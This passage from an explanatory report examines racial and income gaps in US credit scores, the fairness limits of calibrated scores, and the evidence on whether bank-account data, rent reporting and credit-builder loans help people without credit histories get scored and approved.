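VantageScore's own test, which found no bias, inferred race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and then showed that the use of ZIP codes was the main reason for it. Suppose one ZIP code is 70 percent Black and another is 10 percent Black, everyone else in both is White, and everyone has a score of 650. At the rates in the table, the two ZIP codes would have delinquency rates of 56.8 and 48.4 percent. That is a gap of 8.4 points, although the gap between Black and White borrowers is 14 points. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, similarly found that guessing race from surnames and addresses made racial gaps in small-business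 loan approvals look 43 percent smaller than they were.

A score could also harm a group through disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. To check one way this could happen, the Federal Reserve Board re-estimated its scoring model on people of a single race, so that any feature that had predicted default only by standing in for race would lose its weight. The scores hardly changed. When the Board did the same for age, older people's scores rose and the scores of younger people and recent immigrants fell, because the length of a credit history partly stands in for age.

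The economists Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner used the same records to study disparate impact in more detail, and they too found little sign of it by race. Bakker and colleagues report that this study also confirmed that racial differences in scores come from payment records, not the age of accounts. But re-estimating a model doesn't change what is in the files. If phone companies report only the customers who don't pay, a model trained on one race uses the same one-sided records as a model trained on everyone.

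### Equal treatment in two senses

The errors look quite different when we compare only people who repaid. Black adults who avoided serious delinquency from 2016 to 2020 started that period with scores 75 points lower, on average, than White adults who did the same. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports a stricter comparison from an earlier draft. Among 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after they were scored, Black consumers scored more than 30 points lower than White consumers.

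So the same score is too generous to Black borrowers by one test and too harsh by another. The second test checks for what researchers call balance, which means that people with the same outcome had the same average score beforehand in both groups. A score can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a lender gives everyone a predicted risk of either 10 or 50 percent, and both predictions are exactly right in both groups.

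| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a predicted risk of 10% | 80 | 40 |
| People with a predicted risk of 50% | 20 | 60 |
| Default rate (%) | 18 | 34 |
| Average predicted risk of those who repay (%) | 14.9 | 28.2 |
| Average predicted risk of those who default (%) | 32.2 | 45.3 |

Among people who repay, those in B have nearly twice the predicted risk of those in A, because more of them come from the riskier half of the table. The lender could lower B's predicted risks until the two groups of repayers matched, but then a prediction of 10 percent would correspond to a higher default rate in B than in A.

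Horwich credits the general result to the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, and the core of it takes two lines. Let μ be a group's default rate, c the average predicted risk of its members who repay, and d the average for those who default. In a calibrated score, the average prediction for the whole group equals its default rate, so

μ = (1 − μ)c + μd, which gives μ = c / (1 + c − d).

If c and d are the same in both groups, μ must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, where c = 0 and d = 1 and the formula is undefined. So when the groups' default rates differ, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also balanced for both repayers and defaulters.

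A calibrated score could have the same average in both groups for repayers alone, but only if it separated good risks from bad ones better in the group with the higher default rate. Real scores do the opposite, since they are less accurate for minority applicants. More informative credit files could narrow the gap between repayers' average scores without any change in how people repay.

### Income, wealth and childhood

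Differences in income and wealth explain only part of the difference in delinquency between Black and White adults. In the main sample, the delinquency rate is 0.35 percentage points lower for each additional percentile of household income. Black adults ranked about 16 percentiles below White adults in income, which accounts for about 5.5 points of the 37-point difference in delinquency, or 15 percent. Accounting for changes in income over five years raises that share to 19 percent, and adding survey data on wealth raises it to 33 percent. Even among 4,100 people whose household income exceeded $300,000 in all five years, the difference was still 37 points.

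Bakker and colleagues conclude that income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps in credit scores by race, parental income and hometown. They call this an upper bound because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that help them repay, and the estimate includes the effect of those advantages. That reasoning is sound if income and wealth were measured well, but annual income doesn't show whether someone went a month without pay, and the wealth figures cover only about 7,200 people. These limitations could make income and wealth look less important than they are.

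Demands from relatives and friends may also matter. The researchers surveyed 702 young adults online and asked whether they had missed a payment in the past year. The rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black respondents than for White respondents with similar education and backgrounds. After the researchers accounted for how much money people gave to others, how much they could borrow and how often others asked them for help, the difference was 2 points. The survey is small and shows only a correlation, but it covers demands that tax records would miss.

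The evidence on childhood is stronger because it uses families who moved. Suppose a family with children aged 5 and 15 moves to a county where people are less likely to fall behind on debt payments. If the place matters, the younger child should repay better as an adult than the older one, having spent ten more years of childhood there. Bakker and colleagues find that each extra year in a county with a delinquency rate 1 percentage point lower reduces a child's own later rate by about 0.02 points, and that the effect stops at around age 25. Childhood exposure accounts for 52 percent of the differences between hometowns, or 50 percent when comparing siblings. Adult income explains no more than about a tenth of this effect.

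These estimates concern differences between places, and the paper describes their extension to race and class as suggestive. They do count against the version of the feedback loop in which local lenders make people worse at repaying, because in that case moving as an adult should matter too.

But earlier lending can affect a person's childhood. A parent's credit score alone accounts for 37 percent of the difference in delinquency between Black and White adults, and earlier refusals of credit may have affected that score. Bakker and colleagues also cite research on Native American reservations, where growing up around banks reduced delinquency in adulthood.

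### Delinquency is not a neutral yardstick

Scores understate later differences in delinquency. This would suggest that the scoring system doesn't cause the gap, and that lenders if anything see too small a gap, but only if delinquency fairly measures how risky people would have been without the system. There are two reasons to doubt that it does.

Scores had already affected people's borrowing before the researchers measured delinquency. As with the stable models in the previous section, a score can be calibrated to a risk it helped create, for instance by raising a borrower's interest rate.

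This objection is weaker for people who have the same score, because any terms based on the score should be the same for them. Other terms could still differ. The Federal Reserve Board found that Black borrowers seemed to pay somewhat higher interest on car and installment loans than White borrowers with similar scores. Someone who has been refused a credit card may also have no other way to cover a phone bill when short of cash. But Bakker and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving people $1,000 a month for three years did not significantly change delinquencies, so a shortage of cash may not be the main problem.

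The second doubt concerns bills that reach a credit file only when they go unpaid. Suppose Maya and Ben each pay 47 of the year's 48 household bills on time, and the remaining one goes to a collection agency. Maya has no loans, so the collection is the only entry in her file for the year. Ben's file also shows 24 on-time payments on a card and a car loan. The same rule is therefore harder on people who mostly pay bills and seldom borrow.

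The same rule affects the test of the score. Bakker and colleagues list collections among the things people fell behind on, so a missed phone bill seems to count as a failed prediction just as a missed loan payment does. They report broadly similar patterns with other measures of delinquency, so collections are unlikely to produce the whole result. But the difference between 61 and 47 percent does not measure how well the score predicts who will repay a mortgage, which is what a mortgage lender wants to know.

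Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, and a 2024 version of their paper found no evidence of miscalibration by race, according to Bakker and colleagues. Several differences between their study and Bakker and colleagues' could explain the different result. People who apply for a mortgage have usually saved for one and expect to qualify, so Black and White applicants with the same score may resemble each other more than Black and White adults in general. Lenders also screen applicants using facts outside the credit file. In the 2021 version, Blattner and Nelson judged applicants by how they repaid other loans over two years, while Bakker and colleagues counted every kind of delinquency over four. The 2021 version also used race inferred from names and addresses, and mistakes in classifying people make groups look more alike, as the ZIP code example shows.

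Their main finding, that scores are noisier for minority applicants, is compatible with either result. It could even help produce the pattern at 650, a score above the Black average and below the White average. If scores contain random error, that error is more likely to have raised the scores of Black adults at 650 and lowered the scores of White adults at 650.

### Dividing up the gap

No study has directly measured the feedback loop's share of the gap. The 88-point difference in 2008 gives a rough idea of how large that share could be.

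| Part of the file | Points of the gap | Possible role of earlier lending |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized-user accounts | About 11 | Parents' access to credit |
| Age and type of first account | About 1 | Refusals of first applications |
| Late payments, collections, bankruptcies | 50 to 57 | Expensive terms or no credit to fall back on |
| Everything else | 19 to 27 | Low credit limits, repeated applications |

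The ranges are there because Bakker and colleagues describe the 65 percent in two ways. Their text gives it as a share of the whole gap, while their table gives it as a share of what was left after the first two steps.

The simplest form of the loop, in which lenders refuse a first application and the person's file stays empty, accounts for almost none of the gap. Inherited card histories account for at most an eighth, and past refusals may be responsible for only part of that. Lenders' decisions could explain more of the gap in the last row. A $200 balance uses 40 percent of a $500 limit but only 4 percent of a $5,000 limit, so a cautious lender who sets a low limit can lower a borrower's score even if the borrower never misses a payment. Even if lenders' decisions caused everything outside the late-payment row, they would explain only about 35 to 43 percent of the gap.

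Attributing the other 50 to 57 points to the loop would require evidence that lending decisions cause people to miss payments, and that evidence is weak. Some of those points may still come from the scoring system more broadly, because the bureaus seldom receive records of the on-time payments that would offset an unpaid bill. To measure that part, researchers would need complete phone and utility records for the people in the linked data, so they could rescore them with both on-time and missed payments included.

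To measure the loop, a lender could approve a random half of the young first-time applicants just below its cutoff. Researchers would link both halves to the same census and tax records and compare their credit files ten years later. The loop's contribution would be roughly the difference in refusal rates between racial groups multiplied by the effect of a refusal. If lenders refused Black applicants 20 percentage points more often, and a refusal at age 20 lowered a person's score at 30 by 40 points, refusals would explain 8 points of the 97-point gap at that age. For refusals to explain half the gap, each one would have to lower the score by about 240 points.

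## Whether bank-account and other alternative data reach people without scores

Dana paid her rent and phone bill on time for four years. The credit bureaus had no record of these payments, though her bank did. Lenders increasingly try to use such bank records, which are a kind of alternative data, meaning information not normally in a bureau's file. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) divides alternative data into financial data, mostly from deposit accounts, and non-financial data, such as a person's education, type of phone or online behavior.

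With these data, a lender knows more about an applicant before deciding, but it still doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid. In the earlier notation, the data add facts to X but leave P(repay | X, refused) unknown. They can still reduce the bias. If the loan officers in the earlier example had recorded applicants' savings, the next model could have accounted for the officers' reason for approving people, but it would still have had no borrowers with low savings to learn from.

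### From a bank login to a decision

When lenders use deposit-account records to evaluate applicants, they call it cash-flow underwriting. The details below come from the method in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a paper for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization in Washington.

1. Consent: the applicant chooses which accounts to share and lets a data aggregator, a company that connects to many banks, collect the records.
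2. Data pull: the aggregator retrieves balances and transactions, with the date, amount and description of each transaction.
3. Sorting: software assigns each transaction to a category, such as salary, rent or loan payment. The aggregator in this study used 64 categories. The developer also removes transfers between the applicant's own accounts, which would otherwise look like income. Zhao and Cochran did this by matching equal deposits and withdrawals within three days of each other.
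4. Features: the developer turns the transactions into measures such as monthly income, days with a negative balance and the share of income that goes to regular bills. Zhao and Cochran treated payments as recurring if they were over $50, came at regular intervals and appeared at least three times in three months. They ended up with 1,976 features.
5. Model: the developer fits a model to past borrowers, using their bank records from before the loan and their repayment afterwards. A logistic regression in this study typically used 10 to 20 of the features.

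Suppose Dana shares her accounts in February, before she has a credit file. She takes home $2,600 a month, pays $1,170 for rent and her phone, and spends $1,200 on everything else. She also moves $200 a month into savings, which the software ignores as an internal transfer. She has $3,555 in the bank, enough for 1.5 months of spending, and was overdrawn on one day in the past six months. An invented model might calculate

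log-odds of repaying = 1.5 + 0.4 × months of spending in the bank + 2 × share of income left after regular bills − 0.5 × days overdrawn.

For Dana, this is 1.5 + 0.6 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 2.7, which means a 6.3 percent chance of default. A lender that accepts risks of up to 8 percent would approve her, but one that stops at 3 percent would not, even though it can now score her.

The 6.3 percent is also no more reliable than the training data. If every borrower in that data already had a credit history, the developer is assuming that an overdraft means the same thing for someone who has never borrowed.

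### How many people could get a score

Zhao and Cochran estimate that 18 to 40 million American adults without much credit history could be scored from bank data. They started from about 50 million unscored adults, a figure that comes from applying the CFPB's original 2010 rates to the 2023 population. The CFPB's newer estimate is about 32 million.

With that number, the range is lower. The high estimate assumes that about 80 percent of unscored people have a bank account, which gives 26 million. The low estimate assumes that all adults without a bank account, 6.4 percent of the population or about 16.5 million people, also lack a score. Subtracting them from 32 million leaves about 16 million. (The same subtraction from 50 million leaves 33 million, so the published low figure of 18 million doesn't seem to follow from its own assumptions.)

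Having a bank account also does not guarantee usable data. Zhao and Cochran began with 750,266 people who had linked a bank account to an aggregator's service. They dropped 12 percent because the bank data were of low quality and another 31 percent because the records lacked six months of history from a heavily used checking account. Some of these people had probably linked only a secondary account, and a lender could ask them to link their main one. Others may use cash for most purchases or may have opened their account recently.

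A lender may still have little reason to make the loan. In a Federal Reserve example, a $500 loan repaid in three installments at an annual rate of 36 percent brings in $30.30. If a borrower who defaults repays nothing, one default cancels the revenue from 16 good loans. The lender then breaks even at a default rate of 5.7 percent, before any other costs. On those terms, a loan to Dana would lose about $3 on average. Reading bank statements by hand used to make such loans even less profitable. Automated analysis removes much of that cost, which the Federal Reserve considers one reason banks have begun to offer small loans this way.

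### Tests on people who already had credit

FinRegLab's first study, *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), analyzed six non-bank companies that lent to consumers or small businesses: Accion, Brigit, Kabbage, LendUp, Oportun and Petal. FinRegLab and the consulting firm Charles River Associates compared the companies' cash-flow measures with traditional scores and checked both against borrowers' repayment records. FinRegLab's *Fact Sheet* concludes that cash-flow data can help lenders assess applicants without a traditional credit history, and can separate better from worse risks among borrowers with similar scores.

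This study has the advantage of using real loans from companies trying to reach people other lenders turned away. But each company had chosen its borrowers partly by looking at their cash flow, so the study could not show how applicants with worse-looking bank accounts would have repaid. The loans also ranged from consumer credit to small-business finance, so the result is better evidence on whether the data are useful at all than on how useful they are for someone like Dana.

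The 2025 study is much larger and separates the effect of new data from the effect of a better model. Zhao and Cochran linked bank records to bureau files for 424,546 people who had opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and predicted whether they would default on it within 12 months. About 2.3 percent did. The table gives results for borrowers whose accounts the researchers did not use for training. The last column shows the share of people with a predicted default risk below 3 percent, a cutoff Zhao and Cochran consider typical of mainstream lenders.

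| Model | AUC | Would be approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau data | 0.865 | 65.2 |
| Logistic regression, bureau and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7 |
| XGBoost, bureau data | 0.883 | 67.7 |
| XGBoost, bureau and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2 |

Bank data improved both models, but switching to machine learning helped about six times as much. The study included no one without a score, so it doesn't show how much bank data would help for them. The researchers had matched bank and bureau records through an existing loan, so everyone in the data had already borrowed. Of the original 750,266 people, only 2,588 had no score, or about one in 300, compared with about one in eight American adults. Zhao and Cochran excluded them because they wanted to compare every model with a conventional score. At the sample's average default rate, only about 60 of them would have defaulted, too few for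 a precise test.

Zhao and Cochran believe that the gains would have been larger with more such people in the sample, but acknowledge that their data can't confirm this. The belief is plausible, since a bank statement adds more to an empty credit file than to a full one. They also had no data on people whose applications were all refused. They argue that this matters less than it would with data from a single lender, because their sample includes people whom one lender refused and another accepted.

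The CFPB instead asked people about their finances. According to Troutman Pepper's *CFPB Releases Blog Post Favoring Use of Self-Reported Cash Flow Data*, the agency linked answers from a 2019 survey to its credit panel and suggested that cash flow may show people's ability to repay better than a credit score does. The CFPB drew its sample from credit files, so this analysis also leaves out anyone without a credit file.

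### Who gains and who loses

More information can hurt an applicant as well as help. The next table shows the FinRegLab study's results for a logistic regression that combined a conventional credit score with bank data, again with a 3 percent cutoff. The last two columns show how many of the people who later defaulted would have been approved.

| Group | Approved, score only (%) | Approved, with bank data (%) | Defaulters approved, score only (%) | Defaulters approved, with bank data (%) |
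|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate income | 41.4 | 38.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Middle to upper income | 69.7 | 71.5 | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| Recent serious negative mark | 9.6 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Black or Hispanic | 56.8 | 57.5 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| White | 68.9 | 70.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |

Approvals rose for people with a recent negative mark, perhaps because their bank accounts showed that they had recovered. Approvals also rose slightly for Black and Hispanic borrowers, though the gap with White borrowers hardly changed. But approvals fell for people with lower incomes, and the income gap grew from 28 to 33 percentage points. One explanation is that some people with low incomes pay every bill on time but keep almost nothing in reserve. A credit score reflects their payments but not their low balances, which bank data show.

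Zhao and Cochran emphasize that the new models approved fewer lower-income people who went on to default, which spares those people damage to their credit records. That is a benefit, but most of the people who lost approval would have repaid. Even if one in ten lower-income borrowers had defaulted, the table implies that people who repaid would account for about 97 percent of the net fall in approvals. A lender with a 3 percent cutoff always refuses many people who would repay, and when it uses bank data, more of those people have lower incomes.

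The CFPB's figures for Upstart, an online lender, look more favorable. Upstart's model combined machine learning with data on education and employment. In 2017 the CFPB gave the company a no-action letter, a form of regulatory reassurance about its use of these data under fair-lending law. In return, Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, published in 2019, reports that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than the traditional model and gave approved borrowers interest rates 16 percent lower on average. Applicants with FICO scores from 620 to 660 were approved about twice as often, those under 25 were approved 32 percent more often, and those with incomes below $50,000 were approved 13 percent more often. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent across the racial, ethnic and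 sex groups tested.

These results come from Upstart's own simulations, which the CFPB did not replicate, and they cover only people who chose to apply to Upstart. They also combine the effects of the new data and of machine learning, because the traditional model used neither. In FinRegLab's study, machine learning produced most of the gain, and the same could be true here. The CFPB's announcement discussed millions of people without scores but gave no results for them. In June 2022, the CFPB ended the arrangement at Upstart's request so that the company could change its models without additional review, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022).

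*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) uses records from a large online lending platform. Invisible primes are people with low scores and short credit histories who are nevertheless unlikely to default. The platform's model approved many more of them than a traditional model would have, and at lower rates. Unlike a pure simulation, the study includes actual repayment by people whom the traditional model would have refused, data that is usually missing because of selective labels. However, it covers only those whom the platform's model approved. The traditional model was again one that the platform maintained for regulatory reporting, so real competitors might have approved more people than it did. Invisible primes also have scores, so the study is better evidence about people with thin files than about people with no files.

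### Loans to people without a score

The best evidence on unscored people comes from companies that extended credit to them anyway. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 purchases at a German online furniture store that shipped goods first and let customers pay later. They used a "digital footprint" of about ten facts that the store recorded automatically, including the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, and whether the customer had mistyped an email address. Among customers with a credit bureau score, the footprint had an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.683 for the score and 0.736 for both together.

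About 15,600 customers had no bureau score. The footprint ranked them by default risk as well as it ranked scored customers, with an AUC of 0.722. They defaulted more often, at about 2.5 percent compared with 0.9 percent for scored customers. Because the store let them pay later, it could learn which unscored customers were safe from whether they paid. But it had not offered this to the customers it considered riskiest, and paying a furniture bill within two weeks is a much smaller test than repaying a car loan.

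Phone records seem to work similarly. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2020), Björkegren and Grissen matched call records from a South American phone company to whether customers later repaid credit from the company. Customers in the riskiest fifth by their measure were 2.8 times as likely to default as those in the safest fifth. The method outperformed bureau data for people with thin files and worked about as well for people with no financial history. Regular phone use may indicate regular income, for example. But the customers already had an account with the company, and people may treat a phone bill differently from a cash loan because they could lose their phone service.

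*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to Dana's situation. The researchers worked with a large lender in Mexico and found that purchases through a delivery app helped predict repayment among borrowers without any credit history. They also note that online lenders mostly lend to people who already have a history and use bureau scores in their models, so the technology to score new people can exist for years without many of them getting loans. Building separate models for men and women made the lender's decisions fairer with little loss of accuracy, but an American lender could not do this because federal law bars it from considering sex.

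PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) describes a new model that the installment lender Affirm now uses at American checkouts. The model is built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and uses the order and timing of events in a person's credit history instead of relying only on summary measures. Affirm says the model has approved people whom earlier models declined, including some with no FICO score. Some of them may still have had a credit file, as Dana did in her first months with a card, so the result doesn't show that the model works for people with no file. Separately, Affirm announced in January 2026 that it would use current information from bank accounts that customers choose to link.

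Few of these studies followed borrowers long enough to learn whether a first loan led to others. FinRegLab's 2025 study stopped after 12 months and looked only at the new account. The German and South American studies measured repayment of one kind of credit. Di Maggio and colleagues report better economic outcomes for the invisible primes who got loans, but those borrowers already had scores. A first approval could also turn out badly, as it did for the average British applicant for high-cost credit.

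### New ways to be left out

Bank-account data cannot help people without bank accounts, and people who struggle to borrow are more likely to lack one. In the 2023 survey that FinRegLab used, 6.4 percent of all adults had no account, compared with 17.9 percent of those who were not confident they could get a credit card.

Sharing data may also stop being a free choice. Suppose 40 applicants have a 4 percent risk of default, 30 have an 8 percent risk and 30 have a 20 percent risk. If nobody shares bank records, a lender sees an average risk of 10 percent. The safest 40 then share theirs to get better terms, which raises the average among the rest to 14 percent. This gives the middle 30 a reason to share too, and once they do, the lender can assume that anyone who refuses has a 20 percent risk. If ten of the safest applicants had kept their records private on principle, the group that refused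 would have an average risk of 16 percent, and those ten would pay for a risk four times their own. None of the studies above tested whether lenders treat a refusal to share this way, but competition gives them a reason to.

Another loop can start when a lender turns someone down. If Dana can't get a small loan for a car repair, she may overdraw her account. Three more overdrawn days would raise her risk in the invented model from 6.3 to 23 percent, so the first refusal would make a second more likely. Repeated overdrafts are common among financially vulnerable households. In a survey cited by the Federal Reserve, 46 percent of such households with a checking account paid overdraft or similar fees in 2022, and about two-thirds of those paid them at least three times.

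Dana could also change how she uses her accounts to lower her predicted risk. Avoiding overdrafts would make her a better risk, but borrowing $2,370 from her aunt just before she applies would lower her predicted risk from 6.3 to 4.3 percent without making her more able to repay. A developer can limit this by averaging balances over a year, since one unusual month then has only a twelfth of the effect. However, the model's predictions would also take longer to reflect a job loss. Zhao and Cochran calculated features over periods from 30 to 365 days.

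Non-financial data are more likely to stand in for race or class. In the German study, iPhone users defaulted less often than Android users, probably in part because they had more money. Education can have the same problem. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan offers from Upstart for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. The test used very few profiles and could not show whether graduates of the two universities repay differently. Even if they do, the Howard graduate would be paying more because of how other people repaid, which was Capon's objection to scorecards in 1978.

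Bank data are easier to defend, because income and spare cash directly affect whether someone can afford a payment. They are also less familiar than bureau data, and the Federal Reserve warns that many models have never been through a full business cycle. FinRegLab's borrowers all opened their accounts during an expansion, and the researchers tested the models on accounts from the same 12 months. In a recession, lenders might learn much less about the following year from a regular paycheck.

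### Rules on access and fairness

Cash-flow lending depends on whether banks have to hand over a customer's records. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act that required banks to share account data for free with companies the customer had authorized. Banks sued, and in 2025 the agency decided to reconsider the rule. That October a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. Access therefore depends largely on contracts between banks and aggregators, and JPMorgan Chase has negotiated fees for it. Fees matter most for small loans. A $2 fee per data pull would take about 7 percent of the revenue from the $500 loan described above.

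Lenders are adopting these data anyway. According to PYMNTS's *AI Rewrites Lending for Borrowers FICO Scores Miss*, Chase and PayPal have announced links with providers of cash-flow data such as Nova Credit. Federal bank regulators have encouraged responsible use since 2019, when they wrote that cash-flow data may carry less risk than other alternative data. The Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook reprinted the 2025 review in October in *Alternative Data* (2026) and promised a later article on compliance when lenders use AI.

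The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. An applicant can understand and act on "frequent overdrafts", but may not be able to do the same with a pattern across hundreds of transaction descriptions. Zhao and Cochran note that some lenders therefore avoid using the descriptions.

The law on disparate impact is less settled. Regulators have long interpreted fair-lending law to forbid it unless the rule that causes it serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. By July 2025 the Trump administration had announced plans to eliminate liability for disparate impact, and in November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B. Without that liability, a lender using education or phone data would have less reason under federal law to look for an equally accurate model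 with smaller racial gaps. Deliberate discrimination would remain illegal, and states can apply their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which the state accused of using a model that penalized Black and Hispanic applicants by considering the average default rates of their colleges.

In the mortgage market, the newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, rely on credit bureau files, so they can't use checking-account data that isn't in those files. They can count rent and utility payments if someone has reported them to the bureaus. Since November 2022, Freddie Mac's underwriting software has let lenders submit bank records separately, with the borrower's permission, and it counts them only if they help the application. This protects applicants whose balances look weak, but someone with no credit file still needs a lender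 willing to put the application together.

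## Creating repayment records where none exist

Bank records can help a lender judge Dana before her first loan, but her credit file stays empty. She could fill it by paying for a product that generates payment reports, or by getting her landlord to report her rent. A lender could also approve people like her without knowing how they will repay, and learn from the results.

### Paying for a record

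With a credit-builder loan, the borrower pays first and gets the money afterwards. St. Louis Community Credit Union puts $600 of its own money into a locked account. The borrower makes 12 monthly payments of about $54, and after each one the credit union moves $50 into her savings account. She pays $648 in total and receives $600, so the record costs her $48. The credit union reports both on-time and late payments, and the bureaus treat the account as an ordinary installment loan.

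The economist Jeremy Burke and four colleagues tested this loan in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*. They recruited 1,531 interested members and randomly told about half to take an online financial course first. Only six people started the course, and staff often waived it, but the requirement still put people off. Within 18 months, 12 percent of those told to take the course had opened the loan, compared with 30 percent of the others.

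Easier access to the loan had no clear effect on average. The chance of having a FICO score rose by 1.8 percentage points (standard error 1.5). Among people who already had a score, the average score fell by 1.9 points (standard error 2.7). But after six months, the third of members with the least installment borrowing had gained about 15 points, while the third with the most had lost about 17. Those with the most had fallen further behind on payments, mostly on their other loans.

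These figures average over everyone who got the offer, including the majority who turned it down. The offer raised the share who opened the loan by only 18 percentage points, so the effect on people who opened it because of the offer is about 5.5 times as large. For those with little other borrowing, that implies a gain of 70 to 80 points. CFPB's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020) summarizes an earlier analysis of the same trial, which split people only by whether they had existing debt. The effect on scores differed by about 12 points between these groups, or by 60 points among people who opened the loan. Opening the loan also raised the chance of having a score by 24 percent for people with no existing loans. By 18 months, Burke and colleagues could no longer detect any difference in the effect on scores.

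About 40 percent of borrowers paid more than 30 days late at least once, and a late payment can stay in a credit file for seven years. After a missed payment, the credit union uses the locked money to pay off the loan and closes the account. This protects the borrower from a more serious mark, but it also limits what anyone can learn from the loan, because developers usually train scores to predict a 90-day delinquency, which these loans can't produce.

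The choice to open the loan was itself informative. Members who opened one went on to have scores 11 points higher than those who didn't, after accounting for their starting scores, even though the loan had no average effect. Burke and colleagues suggest that bureaus label these loans separately so that lenders can use this signal. The signal would probably weaken if people learned that lenders rewarded opening the loan.

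A secured card requires a deposit, usually equal to the credit limit, but often no credit check. *The Market for Credit-Building*, a New York Fed report (Nair and Crawford, 2026), estimates that 0.9 percent of consumers have a secured card and 0.3 percent have a credit-builder loan, while 18 percent have no score or damaged credit. The average score is 641 for secured-card users and 576 for people with credit-builder loans, which suggests that many use these products to repair a record rather than start one. At a 2018 CFPB symposium, one panelist suggested that the deposit discourages people with low incomes, and another said that some companies do little to market the cards.

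Becoming an authorized user costs nothing, but it mainly helps people whose relatives have good credit. And because the cardholder makes the payments, they reveal little about how the new user would repay.

### Reporting rent and other bills

Dana's rent is her largest bill, and a landlord or a reporting service can report her payments to the credit bureaus in two ways. Full-file reporting includes on-time and late payments, while positive-only reporting includes only on-time ones. Toh (2026), in *Building Credit with Rent Data*, cites a survey in which 13 percent of renters said someone had reported their rent in 2025. A California law now requires many landlords to offer tenants positive-only reporting. Newer versions of FICO and VantageScore count reported rent, but older ones generally don't, so whether the record helps Dana may depend on which version a lender uses.

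The best evidence comes from a randomized trial by the Urban Institute. Harati (2025), in *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters*, summarizes the results for 269 tenants in six subsidized housing developments. Reporting only on-time rent payments raised the share of tenants with a score by 12 percentage points and seemed to raise the chance of a score above 600 by 25 percent. According to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025), reporting for the comparison group began four months later, so the trial could measure the effect of a four-month head start but not whether the gains last.

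It also measured VantageScore, which can score an account after one month. Four months of rent payments alone would not have met FICO's six-month minimum unless the service had also reported earlier payments.

The trial provides no evidence that tenants got more loans. Card balances and total debt fell among tenants whose rent was reported, though the researchers advised caution about this result. Toh calls the effect on access to credit an open question.

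Larger studies are less reliable because they lack a comparison group. In September 2022, Fannie Mae began paying for positive-only rent reporting at apartment buildings it finances. By February 2023, Fannie Mae's *New Milestone Our Positive Rent Payment Pilot* reported that about 7,000 renters had gained a score, out of more than 160,000 enrolled apartments. It also reported an average gain of 45 points, but only among people whose scores had improved, so the figure would be the same even if half of all tenants' scores had fallen by 45 points.

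*Potential Impacts of Credit Reporting Public Housing Rental Payment Data* (2020), a study by HUD, the federal housing department, and the research organization PERC, simulated adding rent records to public housing tenants' files, using FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. According to PERC's summary, *New Report Explores Problem of 'Credit Invisibility' Among HUD-Assisted Households*, the share of tenants without a usable score fell from 49 to 7 percent under one model and from 11 percent to zero under the other. Many still had subprime scores. With full-file reporting, scores rose for 23 percent of tenants under one model and 61 percent under the other, according to CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association. The benefit of a rent record therefore depends heavily on which score the lender buys.

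Services such as Experian Boost do something similar for utility and phone bills, searching a customer's bank account for on-time payments and adding them to the credit file. *Rent and Utility Payment Data Improve Credit Scores for Underserved Consumers* (2021), which reports a simulation by VantageScore, the company that sells the score, found that these payments raised scores most for people with little in their files. *Utility, Telecommunications, and Rental Data in Underwriting Credit*, from the nonprofit FinRegLab, concludes more cautiously that such data could help many people but are not a complete solution.

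### When missed payments count too

Full-file reporting can harm the people it is supposed to help. Toh used a 2024 survey to group renters by how they rated their own credit and whether they had fallen behind on rent.

| Renters | Low or no score, rent on time (%) | Low or no score, behind on rent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 17 |
| With unmet credit needs | 48 | 31 |
| Without unmet credit needs | 40 | 9 |

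Renters in the first column could gain from either method. Those in the second might gain a little from positive-only reporting, but full-file reporting could lower their scores. Renters who can't get the credit they want are more than three times as likely as others to be in the second column. The table probably overstates how many renters could gain, because some people with low scores already have long credit histories that rent records would hardly change.

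The National Consumer Law Center's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022) argues for positive-only reporting because landlords also check credit files. It cites an estimate that 45 percent of Black renters missed or were late with at least one payment during a year of the pandemic. It also quotes an account of landlords rejecting people with decent scores over a past rent delinquency, in some cases a single payment 30 days late. Full-file reporting could therefore make it harder for a tenant who has fallen behind to find another home.

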